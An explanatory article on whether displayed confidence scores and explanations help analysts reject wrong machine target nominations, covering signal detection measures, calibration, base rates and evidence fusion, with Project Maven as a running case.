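# Whether confidence scores and explanations help analysts reject wrong machine target nominations

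## What the analyst sees and what it means to reject a wrong nomination

Automatic target recognition software searches sensor data for objects of military interest and labels them. Armed forces want it because their sensors collect far more data than people can look at. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a commercial satellite company, estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery. The estimate appears in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a 2026 account of the US military's main targeting platform by CSIS, a Washington think tank. Maven combines many feeds on one map and draws a yellow box around each possible target its computer-vision models find. The United States used it to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran. Human analysts remain responsible for reviewing the labels.

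A nomination is a machine's proposal, sent to a human for review, that some object, place or person is a target of a given kind. Some nominations are wrong, and the analyst's job is to reject them. The screen shows a box and a label, and it can also show a confidence score for how likely the label is to be right, or an explanation of why the software chose it. Finding out whether either addition makes the analyst more likely to reject a wrong nomination takes experiments, and the usual measures of success can easily give the wrong answer.

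US doctrine also uses the word "nominate", but for something people do. Under *JP 3-60* (2018), the joint targeting manual of the US armed forces, the commanders of the air, land and other components nominate targets to the commander of the whole force, who keeps the target lists. A machine nomination comes earlier, and an analyst must accept it before it can go further.

### One nomination, from radar echo to target list

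In an invented example, an aircraft maps a valley with synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds an image from radar echoes. A truck carrying steel pipes is parked beside a farm track. The analyst's screen shows a box around the truck labeled "missile launcher, 87%".

SAR images do not resemble photographs, and *The Effects of the Reliability of an Automatic Target Recognition System*, a study of Israeli Air Force image analysts by Setter, Marciano and colleagues, describes them as quite difficult to interpret. Brightness in a SAR image shows how strongly a surface reflects radar, so a stack of pipes may look much like a launch tube. The analyst can check when and from what angle the aircraft took the image, and whether a second pass or an ordinary photograph exists. The analyst can also consider whether the object is a decoy, since *JP 3-60* lists the enemy's deception measures among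 the characteristics of a target, along with its shape, size and radar reflectivity.

The detector then picks out a patch of the image, compares it with patterns learned from labelled examples, and returns the class that fits best. A typical detector chooses from a fixed list, so it can't label a pipe truck correctly if "pipe truck" is not on the list. At this stage, the analyst can compare the object's length with the known length of a launcher and check whether the box holds one vehicle or two. The analyst also needs to check the rest of the image. Setter and colleagues warn of "attentional tunnelling", in which analysts stop scanning whatever the software left unmarked. Even careful rejection of wrong nominations won't recover a launcher that the detector missed.

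The 87% is harder to check because nothing in the image can confirm or refute it. The analyst would need a record of past nominations to see whether the score is calibrated, meaning that about 87 in 100 nominations with that score turned out to be right.

Someone has also decided which detections reach the screen. Planet, a satellite-imagery company, offers a viewer with a filter that shows only detections above a chosen score, and a review mode in which the user cycles through the detections and removes false positives. Such a filter would hide our pipe truck if set at 90%, and at 50% the truck may be one box among hundreds. The analyst should at least know what the threshold is. The screen might also show an explanation, such as a coloured overlay on the pixels that most influenced the label, pictures of real launchers for comparison, or a written reason.

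To decide whether to accept or reject a nomination, the analyst can look harder at the picture or ask what the object is doing there. *JP 3-60* separates a target's physical characteristics from its functional ones, such as its normal activity, and warns that the functional ones are often difficult to discern. The analyst can check whether there are support vehicles or a construction site nearby, and whether intercepted signals put a missile unit in this valley at all. A rejection can also be useful beyond the case in hand, since more analyst feedback to the models is one of the aims listed in *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, a statement from NGA, the US imagery-intelligence agency.

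If the analyst accepts the nomination, the pipe truck moves to the next step in targeting. In the public demonstrations of Maven that CSIS describes, a user works in one interface to select a detected target, compare the available weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel, and order the strike. Other people also check targeting information along the way. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* makes commanders, planners and intelligence staff in each unit responsible for the validity and accuracy of the information they receive. Its examples are mostly coordinates, elevations, impact angles and fusing instructions, which could all be correct even if the target is a truck full of pipes. There also isn't always much time to check. The Air Force's deliberate planning looks 72 to 96 hours ahead, but targets that turn up during the current day's operations go through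 a separate "dynamic" process, which is likely to include vehicles that can drive away.

### Two meanings of "confidence"

Software displays often label a number like 87% "confidence". Intelligence analysts already use that word to mean something else, and the difference matters when they decide how closely to check a nomination.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, sets out the analysts' usage in ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015). An analyst reports the likelihood of an event with a fixed vocabulary: "likely" covers 55 to 80%, "very likely" 80 to 95%, and so on. Confidence is a separate matter. It grades the basis for the judgement, including the quantity and quality of the source material and the logic that connects it to the conclusion. Analysts must not put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence,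 to avoid confusing the two. (These are the terms of the 2015 directive as amended in 2022. ODNI's page *IC Analytic Standards* gives June 2023 as the date of a further revision.)

The machine's 87% is at best a likelihood. An analyst who believed it could write that the vehicle is very likely a missile launcher, then add in a separate sentence that confidence is low because the judgment rests on one radar pass. Those statements do not contradict each other. But someone who reads "confidence 87%" on a screen as a grade for the evidence mistakes a guess from a single image for a well-sourced finding. A research paper from the National Intelligence University found that analysts and agencies also drew the lines between confidence levels inconsistently, because ODNI's directive did not define them.

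### Four possible outcomes

Once the truth is known, a nomination and the analyst's answer to it can fall out in four ways.

| | Machine right (a launcher) | Machine wrong (a pipe truck) |
|---|---|---|
| **Analyst accepts** | Hit: appropriate reliance | False alarm: overreliance |
| **Analyst rejects** | Miss: underreliance | Correct rejection: appropriate reliance |

Overreliance is accepting the machine's answer when it is wrong. Appropriate reliance is accepting correct nominations and rejecting wrong ones. The rejection rate is the share of wrong nominations that the analyst rejects. An analyst could reach 100% by rejecting everything, so the rate means little without the share of correct nominations rejected by mistake.

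Total accuracy combines right nominations accepted with wrong nominations rejected, which can make an evaluation misleading. Suppose the software makes 100 nominations, 80 right and 20 wrong. The same analyst reviews comparable batches with a plain box and with a new display.

| | Plain box | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Right nominations accepted | 60 of 80 | 74 of 80 |
| Wrong nominations rejected | 14 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
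| Correct decisions in total | 74 of 100 | 82 of 100 |
| Rejection rate | 70% | 40% |
| Wrong nominations passed on | 6 | 12 |

Accuracy has gone up by eight points, but the number of pipe trucks on the target list has doubled. This can happen whenever most nominations are right, because accepting slightly more of the many right nominations can add more correct decisions than accepting far more of the few wrong ones removes. An analyst who accepted all 100 without looking would score 80%, better than the careful analyst with the plain box, while rejecting nothing.

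Researchers know about this problem and still report accuracy more often than any other measure. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments chosen because they measured appropriate reliance in some objective way. Sixteen reported decision accuracy, 13 overreliance and 8 underreliance. Eight reported how often people agreed with the machine, a measure that counts good and bad agreement alike. The participants were novices in 20 of the 22 experiments.

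The review also describes a stricter test, in which the researchers record what each person would have decided alone. If an analyst had already spotted the pipes and then clicks "reject", the answer counts as a correct rejection even though the analyst learned nothing from the display. The four cells don't distinguish that analyst from one who looked again because of the display. To tell them apart, an experiment needs either an answer from each analyst before they see the machine's or a comparison group without the display.

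### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology and engineering that deals with telling signals from noise, offers a simple explanation for why a display would improve one column of the table and worsen the other.

We can imagine that each nominated object gives the analyst an impression of how much it resembles a launcher. Launchers give a stronger impression than trucks on average, but the two groups overlap, so the analyst needs a threshold, called the criterion, above which to accept an object and below which to reject it. Sensitivity is the distance between the two groups of impressions. Lowering the criterion leads the analyst to accept more launchers and more trucks, but doesn't improve the analyst's ability to tell them apart.

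The standard measure of sensitivity is d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of right nominations that the analyst accepts, and the false alarm rate is the share of wrong ones accepted, which is 100% minus the rejection rate. The function z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. An analyst who accepts right and wrong nominations at the same rate has a d′ of zero, whatever that rate is. Benk and Miller (2026) calculate the criterion in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* as c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]. A negative c means the analyst leans towards saying "target", and a positive c means the analyst leans against it.

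With the plain box, the analyst in the table has a hit rate of 75% and a false alarm rate of 30%:

d′ = 0.67 − (−0.52) ≈ 1.20, and c ≈ −0.08

With the new display the rates are 92.5% and 60%:

d′ = 1.44 − 0.25 ≈ 1.19, and c ≈ −0.85

The display lowered the analyst's threshold for accepting nominations but did not change sensitivity. Accuracy rose only because right nominations outnumber wrong ones four to one. A display that led the analyst to accept the same 74 right nominations while still rejecting 14 of the 20 wrong ones would raise d′ to about 1.96, a real improvement in telling launchers from trucks.

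Lowering the bar for accepting a nomination can be correct. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023), a theoretical paper, calculates that a person assisted by a useful detector should accept more readily when the detector has raised an alert and less readily when it has not. How far to move the bar depends on how bad each kind of error is. An analyst who would rather hit a pipe truck than miss a launcher will set a lower bar than one with the opposite priorities. The calculation cannot justify calling this shift an improvement in the analyst's ability to catch errors.

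Experiments have found shifts of this kind. When Setter and colleagues told 12 expert radar-image analysts that a simulated recognition system was highly reliable, the analysts marked more of the real targets and more of the distractors, with no significant effect on sensitivity (d′). With only 12 analysts, the study could have missed a change in sensitivity. Benk and Miller had 290 people decide whether a set of words contained a given theme, with advice from a language model that was right 70% of the time. Compared with people who had no advice, those who saw only a recommendation lowered their criterion by 0.19, and those who also saw an explanation and uncertainty cues lowered it by 0.34. Neither accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups. Participants who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their knowledge didn't affect their criterion. These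 were lay people doing word puzzles, and those without advice were very cautious, so a lower criterion may have done little harm.

People can also be too reluctant to accept machine advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed more than 41,000 decisions from 10 datasets, including skin-cancer diagnosis and the detection of faked videos. When people disagreed with the machine, they switched to its answer only 34% of the time when it was correct, and kept their own answer 80% of the time when the machine was wrong. Treating these results as a hit rate of 34% and a false alarm rate of 20% gives a d′ of roughly 0.4 and a clearly cautious criterion. The 80% rejection rate alone overstates how well people distinguished wrong answers from correct ones, because they also rejected 66% of the correct answers.

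### The claims about explanations and scores

Two claims about displays need testing against this background.

One claim is that explanations raise acceptance whether the machine is right or wrong. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) had crowd workers judge reviews and answer law-school admission questions with a machine's help. Everyone with machine help saw its recommendation and a confidence score, and some also saw an explanation. Explaining the recommended answer tended to make people more accurate when the machine was right and less accurate when it was wrong, though this loss did not appear for book reviews. In signal detection terms, the claim predicts a lower criterion and no gain in d′. If it holds for target analysts, explanations would lead them to reject fewer nominations, whether right or wrong.

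The other claim is that calibrated scores help people rely on the machine when they should. Low scores go with more errors, so analysts can use the scores to decide which nominations to doubt. Setter and colleagues made this argument without testing it. They had given their analysts one reliability figure for a whole block of images, and proposed that a figure for each item would work better, since analysts who relaxed their standards only for high-scoring items would find more targets without a matching rise in false alarms. This claim does predict a higher d′, because the score adds information beyond what the analyst saw in the image. However, Raees and Papangelis list showing the machine's uncertainty among the interventions with no effect on appropriate reliance, based on a single study.

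Even if the claim about scores is true, scores will not help equally with all errors. Of every 100 nominations with a calibrated score of 87%, 13 are wrong. An analyst who uses the scores as intended will check nominations at 87% less carefully and become more likely to accept those 13, while catching more of the errors at 55%. Scores could therefore help the analyst reject more wrong nominations overall and still make it less likely that anyone rejects the pipe truck nomination.

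## How a confidence score is made and when it can be believed

The 87% beside the pipe truck comes from a short calculation that does not ensure the score is calibrated. Engineers can correct the scores by comparing them with past outcomes, but the correction holds only while the system processes the same kinds of object, in similar conditions and roughly the same proportions.

### From raw outputs to a percentage

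For each label on its list, the detector's neural network produces a raw number, which engineers call a logit. A higher logit means that the patch of image looks more like the training examples of that label. Logits have no fixed scale and can be negative. Say the list has three labels, and the network returns 3.0 for "missile launcher", 0.9 for "tank" and −0.6 for "armoured car". Many systems turn logits into percentages with the softmax function, which raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total:

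softmax(zₖ) = e^(zₖ) / [e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + …]

The three results are 20.1, 2.5 and 0.5, or 87%, 11% and 2% of the total. The display shows the largest.

Softmax always divides 100% among the labels on the list, and its output depends only on the differences between the logits. If the truck had looked like none of the three vehicles and the network had returned −5.0, −7.1 and −8.6, the launcher would still have scored 87%. Some detectors instead score each label separately with the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which turns a logit of 1.9 into 87%. An unfamiliar object can then score low on every label, but this isn't guaranteed.

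Engineers often set the minimum score for showing a box, called the threshold, by trial. *From Pixels to Concepts* (2026) tested four detectors that search a picture for whatever the user names in words. For each detector, the researchers tried every threshold from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05 and kept the one that best balanced false boxes against missed objects on a standard set of photographs. The best threshold was 0.15 for two detectors and 0.2 for the other two. The researchers called this calibrating the threshold, but it does not check whether boxes scored 0.2 are right 20% of the time.

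### Checking scores against outcomes

Calibration in the sense that matters to an analyst has an exact definition. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write it as

P(label is right | score = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

No real system meets this perfectly, and nobody can test it at every possible score, because few nominations will share a score of exactly 0.8713. Testers instead group past nominations into bands by score and compare the average score in each band with the share that were right. Here is an invented record of 1,000 nominations.

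| Score band | Nominations | Average score | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 100 | 55% | 50% | 5 points |
| 60–70% | 100 | 65% | 55% | 10 points |
| 70–80% | 150 | 75% | 62% | 13 points |
| 80–90% | 250 | 86% | 70% | 16 points |
| 90–100% | 400 | 96% | 85% | 11 points |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, with each band weighted by the number of nominations in it:

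ECE = Σ (nominations in band / all nominations) × |share right − average score|

For this record, the weighted average gap is 0.10 × 5 + 0.10 × 10 + 0.15 × 13 + 0.25 × 16 + 0.40 × 11, or about 12 points. The gap is larger than average in the band that holds the pipe truck, where an analyst who trusted the scores would expect 14 wrong nominations in 100, and the record shows 30. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues also give the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any band, which is 16 points here.

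Calibration is harder to measure for object detectors. A missed launcher has no box and therefore no score, as *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) points out, so ECE leaves it out. The review also warns that detectors produce many boxes with scores near zero. If the record above included another 9,000 boxes that scored 2% and were right 2% of the time, the ECE would fall from 12 points to 1.2. But the analyst would never see those boxes, and the scores on the screen would be as inflated as before. A buyer therefore needs the calibration error for boxes above the threshold in actual use. According to *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026), Kuzucu and colleagues found that common test procedures used different sets of boxes for accuracy and calibration, and then measured both on the boxes above the threshold.

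A low ECE does not make the scores useful, either. In the invented record, 713 of the 1,000 nominations were right. A system that scored every nomination 71.3% would have an ECE of zero, but its scores would not help the analyst decide which to doubt. Such a system is calibrated but has no resolution. Target recognition researchers have long measured the two properties separately. *Receiver operating characteristic and confidence error metrics* (2005) examined one measure of how well scores separate targets from non-targets and another of the error in the scores. The separation measure, the area under the ROC curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen target gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-target. It is 50% for a system with no resolution.

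### Why scores run high, and how to lower them

Guo and colleagues compared an old five-layer neural network with a modern 110-layer one on a standard set of small photographs in 100 categories. The old network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The modern network was more accurate, but its average confidence was substantially higher than its accuracy.

The study traced part of the problem to training. The usual procedure penalises a network by the negative logarithm of the score it gave to the right label. A score of 87% on the right label incurs a penalty of 0.139, and a score of 99% incurs 0.010. Once a large network labels nearly all its training images correctly, training can therefore still reduce the penalty by pushing the scores towards 100%. In one experiment, the error rate on new images fell from 29% to 27% while the penalty on those images rose, so the probabilities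 got worse even as the labels improved. Calibration error also grew with the depth and width of the networks, though the study could not show cause and effect.

The remedy they recommended, temperature scaling, divides every logit by one number, T, before applying softmax. With T = 1.8, our truck's logits of 3.0, 0.9 and −0.6 become 1.67, 0.50 and −0.33, and the launcher's score drops from 87% to 69%, close to the 70% in the invented record. *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (2022) describes choosing the T that minimises the average penalty on labelled examples. The network should not have trained on those examples. The network itself does not change. Guo and colleagues found temperature scaling more effective on most of their datasets than methods with more adjustable parts, such as Platt scaling, which fits a slope and an offset, and isotonic regression, which fits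 a step function that never decreases.

Temperature scaling cannot change which label scores highest. If a detector gives each box a single sigmoid score, scaling cannot change the order of the boxes either, so a pipe truck that outscored a real launcher before the correction still outscores it afterwards. The corrected scores match the detector's actual accuracy more closely, but they separate right from wrong nominations no better than before.

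### What newer work finds in object detectors

Most calibration research concerns networks that label a whole picture. The 2025 review found little work on object detectors, and reported that the detectors researchers had measured were poorly calibrated both on data like their training data and on other data.

A single calibration figure can mislead because calibration can vary with an object's size and position. *Leveraging Multi-Rater Annotations to Calibrate Object Detectors in Microscopy Imaging* (2026) describes a method by Küppers and colleagues that groups detections by the size and position of the box as well as by score. The same check would suit overhead images, where targets are small. A vehicle in a radar image usually covers only a few hundred pixels, according to *Next-Gen SAR ATR* (Bray and Erteza, 2021), a set of slides from Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory.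 In drone video an object could be as small as three pixels, the journalist Katrina Manson said in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*. A detector could be well calibrated on average because of large, clear objects and still give inflated scores to very small ones.

The microscopy study combined several detectors and treated their agreement as evidence. For each object, it added the scores and divided by the total number of detectors, including those that had found nothing there. With five detectors, an object that two of them scored at 90% would get 36%. Averaging only the two that found it would give 90%.

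Scores are least informative about the parts of an image with no boxes. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) tried to obtain from two common detectors the probability that a region was empty. Detectors do not produce that probability, so the researchers calculated it from scores for single pixels. If each of 1,000 pixels has a 0.5% chance of belonging to an object, and the calculation treats them as independent, the calculated chance that the region is empty is below 1%, even if it is plain desert. The calibration error was 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1. Temperature scaling cut it to 0.54 and Platt scaling to 0.002, but the improvement disappeared when the researchers applied the same correction to regions of another size.

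Microscope slides and driving scenes are very different from radar images of vehicles, so the sizes of these errors may differ for radar. Calibration still needs to be checked at the threshold, and separately for small objects, whatever the kind of image.

### The base rate

A detector can recognise launchers equally well in two valleys and still be right far more often in one of them. For example, a detector might examine 2,000 candidate objects in each valley, flagging 90% of the targets and 1% of the non-targets.

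| | One candidate in ten is a target | One candidate in 200 is a target |
|---|---|---|
| Targets present | 200 | 10 |
| Targets flagged | 180 | 9 |
| Non-targets flagged | 18 | about 20 |
| Share of flags that are right | 91% | 31% |

Bayes' rule gives the same answer for any base rate b, detection rate D and false alarm rate F:

P(target | flag) = (D × b) / [D × b + F × (1 − b)]

The rule also applies to individual scores, where it is easier to use with odds. A score of 87% means odds of 0.87 to 0.13, or 6.7 to 1. If engineers calibrated the detector in the valley where one candidate in ten was a target, the odds before seeing the image were 1 to 9. In the other valley they are 1 to 199, about 22 times lower. Dividing 6.7 by 22 gives odds of 0.3 to 1, so the truck's score should be 23% instead of 87%. This assumes that launchers and trucks look the same in both valleys. The image and the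 displayed score would be identical in either valley, so only someone who knew how rare launchers were in the new valley could make the correction.

Sandia's engineers had this problem with their own software. Bray and Erteza note that their now obsolete recogniser could not calculate confidence correctly without the "target to confuser ratio". A confuser is a non-target that resembles a target, like our truck.

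Another Sandia presentation, *Multinomial Pattern Matching* (Richards, 2020), shows how much the ratio matters. Richards tested a radar recogniser on four types of military vehicle it was built to identify and on one it was not, the ZSU-23 anti-aircraft gun. The recogniser named a vehicle type for 51.6% of the images of the four known types and wrongly did so for 9.2% of the ZSU-23 images. The types it named were correct 89.1% of the time for the four known types, and 83.7% of the time when the ZSU-23 images were included.

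That last figure depends on the test as much as on the recogniser. Judging from the other numbers, nearly three in four of the test images showed a target. If one image in ten had shown a target, only 34% of the answers would have been correct, and with one in 200, about 2%. These are harsh conditions, since a tracked anti-aircraft gun is much easier to mistake for an armoured vehicle than a farm truck is, and the false alarm rate for ordinary objects is probably lower. But displaying the test report's 84% as the chance that a nomination was right would badly mislead the analyst.

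### Sandia's proposed confidence metric

Sandia researchers Richards, Bow and Bray (2003) argued in *An informative confidence metric for ATR* that every target declaration should reach the image analyst with an estimate of its reliability, and complained that the field had mostly ignored this need. They proposed a metric that covers both the declaration and the competing explanations of the same object. They also found that seemingly similar recognition systems can differ fundamentally in whether they can ever identify a target with high confidence.

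Bayes' rule may explain how that can happen. If one candidate in 200 is a target, our detector, which flags 90% of targets and 1% of non-targets, is right in 31% of its flags. A rival that flags only 80% of targets, but just 0.1% of non-targets, is right in 80% of its flags. On a test set split evenly between targets and non-targets, our detector would look better, with 94.5% accuracy against about 90%. But an analyst who has to reject wrong nominations would be much better off with the rival, although it would miss twice as many targets.

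Twenty years later, in the 2023 Sandia report *Confidence Assessment for Automatic Target Recognition*, Richards still described the subject as understudied and often neglected. He blamed the difficulty of the calculation and a lack of careful thought about what confidence should represent. His framework derives a definition of confidence from a few basic principles. Engineers measure the recogniser's behaviour in advance, and the software then does a simple computation for each object when it runs. Richards acknowledges practical difficulties and suggests ways to reduce them.

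Measurements made in advance can show how often launchers, tanks and pipe trucks produce a given result, but the number of each in the valley today has to come from an intelligence estimate, which may be poor. The display could at least show the ratio the score assumes, such as "87%, assuming one candidate in ten is a launcher", so that an analyst can dispute that assumption.

Sandia has also surveyed ways to test whether confidence scores are reliable. Hagopian, Plackowski and colleagues found no existing document that summarised the measures, so in *Confidence Calibration Metrics* they compared the strengths and weaknesses of several and tried some on eight stand-in datasets.

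### Weather, new terrain and unfamiliar objects

A changed base rate is one kind of distribution shift, and anyone who knows the new rate can correct for it with arithmetic. Changes in how things look are harder to correct. In fog, or against a background missing from the training data, the detection and false alarm rates themselves change, and nobody knows the new rates until someone has checked enough nominations on the ground. Temperature scaling doesn't solve this, because Guo and colleagues' methods require correction examples from the same source as the data the system will process.

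*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* describes two studies of car-mounted detectors. Oksuz and colleagues trained a detector on one collection of street images and tested it on another. At its chosen threshold, most of its errors were missed objects. Kuzucu and colleagues tested detectors on street scenes with artificial fog. Isotonic regression improved the calibration of the scores, but the detectors still placed their boxes less accurately. In bad weather, a well-calibrated detector could therefore show an analyst boxes with believable scores while missing more launchers entirely. Both teams also set their thresholds on data from the original conditions, so the miss rate in the new conditions is not guaranteed.

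Objects missing from the training data cause a different error. Bray and Erteza report an early experiment with a network that sorted radar images into "target" and "natural clutter". It had trained on nine vehicle types from a public collection. When they showed it 274 images of a tenth, the D7 bulldozer, it classed every one as a target. They wanted this result because they were trying to separate vehicles from clutter so that analysts wouldn't have to look at the clutter, and the experiment's 99.91% accuracy counts the bulldozers as successes. For an analyst looking for armour, the same output would have been 274 wrong nominations.

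Systems can flag unfamiliar objects by measuring how well an object fits each label, rather than finding which label fits best. The recogniser that Richards tested in 2020 works this way. For each vehicle type and viewing angle, it holds a template showing which pixels should be bright or dark relative to the others. It compares a new image with the template, adds up penalties for the pixels that differ, and puts the total on a scale where genuine examples average about 0 with a standard deviation of 1. A score far above that range means a poor match, and the system uses a cut-off to reject it. Our truck would get a poor match score for every vehicle type, and nothing would force those scores to add up to 100%.

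The cut-off rejected 91% of the ZSU-23 images in Richards' test, but also 48% of the images of real targets. Loosening the cut-off would let more of both through, as it would with an analyst's criterion. Richards writes that military users will generally accept fewer detections in return for fewer false alarms.

Good enough decoys would defeat this kind of check. A convincing dummy launcher fits the launcher template, so it looks familiar and scores high. The enemy also controls how many dummies there are. If there is one real launcher among nine good copies, any given nomination has a 10% chance of being right, whatever score the software computed from appearance. The base rate correction can account for the dummies only if intelligence staff know about them.

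When there are too few data from the new conditions to recalibrate at all, a person can try to judge the machine's limits directly. *Method for Generating Expert Derived Confidence Scores* (2023) describes a pilot project at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, another US government laboratory. An expert studied a sample of an event classifier's results to learn where it succeeded and failed. He then rated his confidence that it could classify similar events, and wrote a reason for each rating. Such a rating could account for snow or an odd viewing angle when the classifier's own score does not. But the expert's mistakes also affect the rating, and he could learn the classifier's limits only from kinds of events that had already occurred.

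### How accurate Maven has been

Project Maven, which produces the recognition models behind the yellow boxes on the Maven display, has met nearly all of these conditions. Its first algorithm went to the Middle East in December 2017 to find objects in drone video. A week into the combat trials, it could identify people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy, according to a Defense One report cited in Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. The early record in Somalia sounds much worse. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book on the project, says Maven's detections there were wrong more than half the time, even after special operators had begun to find them useful.

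Both accounts could be true of the same detector. If a detector marks 80 of 100 vehicles and also puts 100 boxes on rocks and bushes, it has found 80% of the vehicles, but 56% of its boxes are wrong. Press reports can use "accuracy" for either number, and only the share of wrong boxes measures the analyst's workload.

In later figures, accuracy varies with terrain and weather. *Point, click, destroy*, another review of Manson's book, reports that models that succeeded 70% of the time in Afghanistan fell to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty ground. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps could correctly identify a tank 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven, whose rate could drop to 30% in snow.

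New data can repair some of this. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, a recorded interview (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson recalls that when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the algorithms suited neither snow nor tanks. The Americans gathered more satellite images, including pictures of the long column of tanks heading for Kyiv, and had the companies retrain the algorithms overnight. The models then started to find targets. *Point, click, destroy* estimates that a single algorithm needs perhaps 10,000 accurately labelled images. On the first snowy day of a war, an analyst would still be using the old model, with scores calibrated for other weather.

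None of these figures comes with a false alarm rate, a base rate or a breakdown by score, so an analyst can't use them to judge how far to believe a score of 87%. They are also old, and Manson herself warned on Democracy Now! that an early failure does not represent today's algorithms. Recent praise for Maven is mostly about the Maven Smart System, the platform that displays the recognition models' output. CSIS distinguishes the platform from the models, and the gains it reports are in the speed of targeting and the number of staff it takes. Harper (2026), citing a Pentagon official in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reported that more than 100,000 personnel were using the platform by September 2026. Neither the faster targeting nor the number of users shows whether the models have improved.

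A high score can also be justified for a label that is too broad to show whether a target should be attacked. Manson told Democracy Now! that Microsoft, one of the early suppliers, found finer categories too difficult and reduced its labels to "people" and "vehicles". Coarse labels are easier to get right, so their scores can be high and well calibrated. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, describes a case from the 2019 US raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers on their way home from work. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If his account is correct, the label "vehicle" was still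 accurate, and even a perfectly calibrated score would have given the commander no reason to hold back.

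## How scores from several sources are combined and why shared sources inflate them

A nomination often rests on more than one report. Besides the radar image of our truck, there may be drone video of the same track and an intercepted radio call about a missile unit in the valley, each with its own score. Fusion combines these reports into one judgement with one score. *Automatic TLI Recognition System* (Lassahn, 1997) describes an early system, built for arms-control monitoring, that analysed images of a scene from several kinds of sensor together. The aim was to replace several weak and possibly contradictory indications with a single high-confidence statement.

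The usual calculation raises the combined score quickly when reports agree, which is justified if their errors are independent. If the reports share a source, the combined score is too high, and the analyst sees less reason to check a nomination that needs checking.

### Adding log-odds

A probability of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. The strength of a report is its likelihood ratio (LR): how many times more probable the report is if the object is a launcher than if it is not. Bayes' rule multiplies the starting odds by the likelihood ratio of each independent report. Adding logarithms gives the same result:

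final log-odds = starting log-odds + log(LR₁) + log(LR₂) + log(LR₃)

Suppose the object is as likely as not to be a launcher before any report arrives, so the log-odds start at 0. A report that would raise the probability to 80% by itself has a likelihood ratio of 4, so it adds the natural logarithm of 4, or 1.39, to the log-odds. Three such independent reports add 4.16, giving odds of 64 to 1, or a probability of 98.5%.

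Now suppose all three reports repeat one intercepted radio call. The second and third add no new evidence, so the total should stay at 1.39 and the correct score is still 80%. Software that counts all three anyway will display 98.5%. An analyst who trusted that score would expect one or two wrong nominations in 100, but 20 would be wrong.

The starting odds, or base rate, should also count only once. *SpecLook* (2026) combines AI models' answers from different views of an image by multiplying their probabilities. This gives the correct Bayesian choice if every possible answer was equally likely beforehand and the views are independent given the true answer. If each score already includes a base rate, multiplying the scores counts it again with every report.

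In the valley where one candidate in ten is a launcher, the starting odds that a candidate is a launcher are 1 to 9. Three independent reports, each with a likelihood ratio of 4, raise the odds to 64 to 9, or 88%, which is about the score on our truck. If the three reports repeat one observation, the odds are 4 to 9, or 31%, and the nomination is probably wrong.

### Partly dependent reports

Reports are independent here if, once we know what the object is, an error in one makes errors in the others no more or less likely. Three sensors can agree because a launcher is there and still be independent. But the truck's pipes could mislead both the radar and the video, so two reports can share an error even though neither copied the other. An enemy who builds a good decoy is trying to cause such shared errors.

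Many reports fall somewhere between copies and fully independent evidence. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, cite a formula from Clemen and Winkler for k reports whose errors follow a bell curve, with the same spread and a correlation of ρ between each pair:

equivalent number of independent reports = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

Three reports with a correlation of 0.5 provide as much evidence as 1.5 independent ones. In our example with even starting odds, the final odds are then 4^1.5, or 8 to 1, which is a probability of 89%. At the same correlation, a thousand reports would provide slightly less evidence than two independent ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives a similar upper limit for panels of language models that act as judges.

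Shao and colleagues also calculated exact values for yes-or-no reports that are each right 65% of the time. The table shows what three agreeing reports from one source are worth, and the probability they would give if the starting odds were even.

| Correlation between reports | Worth in independent reports | Combined probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 86% |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 69% |
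| 1 | 1.0 | 65% |

At a correlation of only 0.3, the two extra reports together are worth 0.7 of one independent report.

### How dependence enters

When several agencies report the same intercept, each describes the source in its own way, and software that counts reports will count the intercept several times. The CIA had this problem with its sources on Iraqi weapons before the 2003 invasion. *Stung by Exiles' Role, C.I.A. Orders a Shift in Procedures* (Jehl, 2004) reports that an internal review found cases in which one source had different descriptions, so an analyst might believe a second source had corroborated the first.

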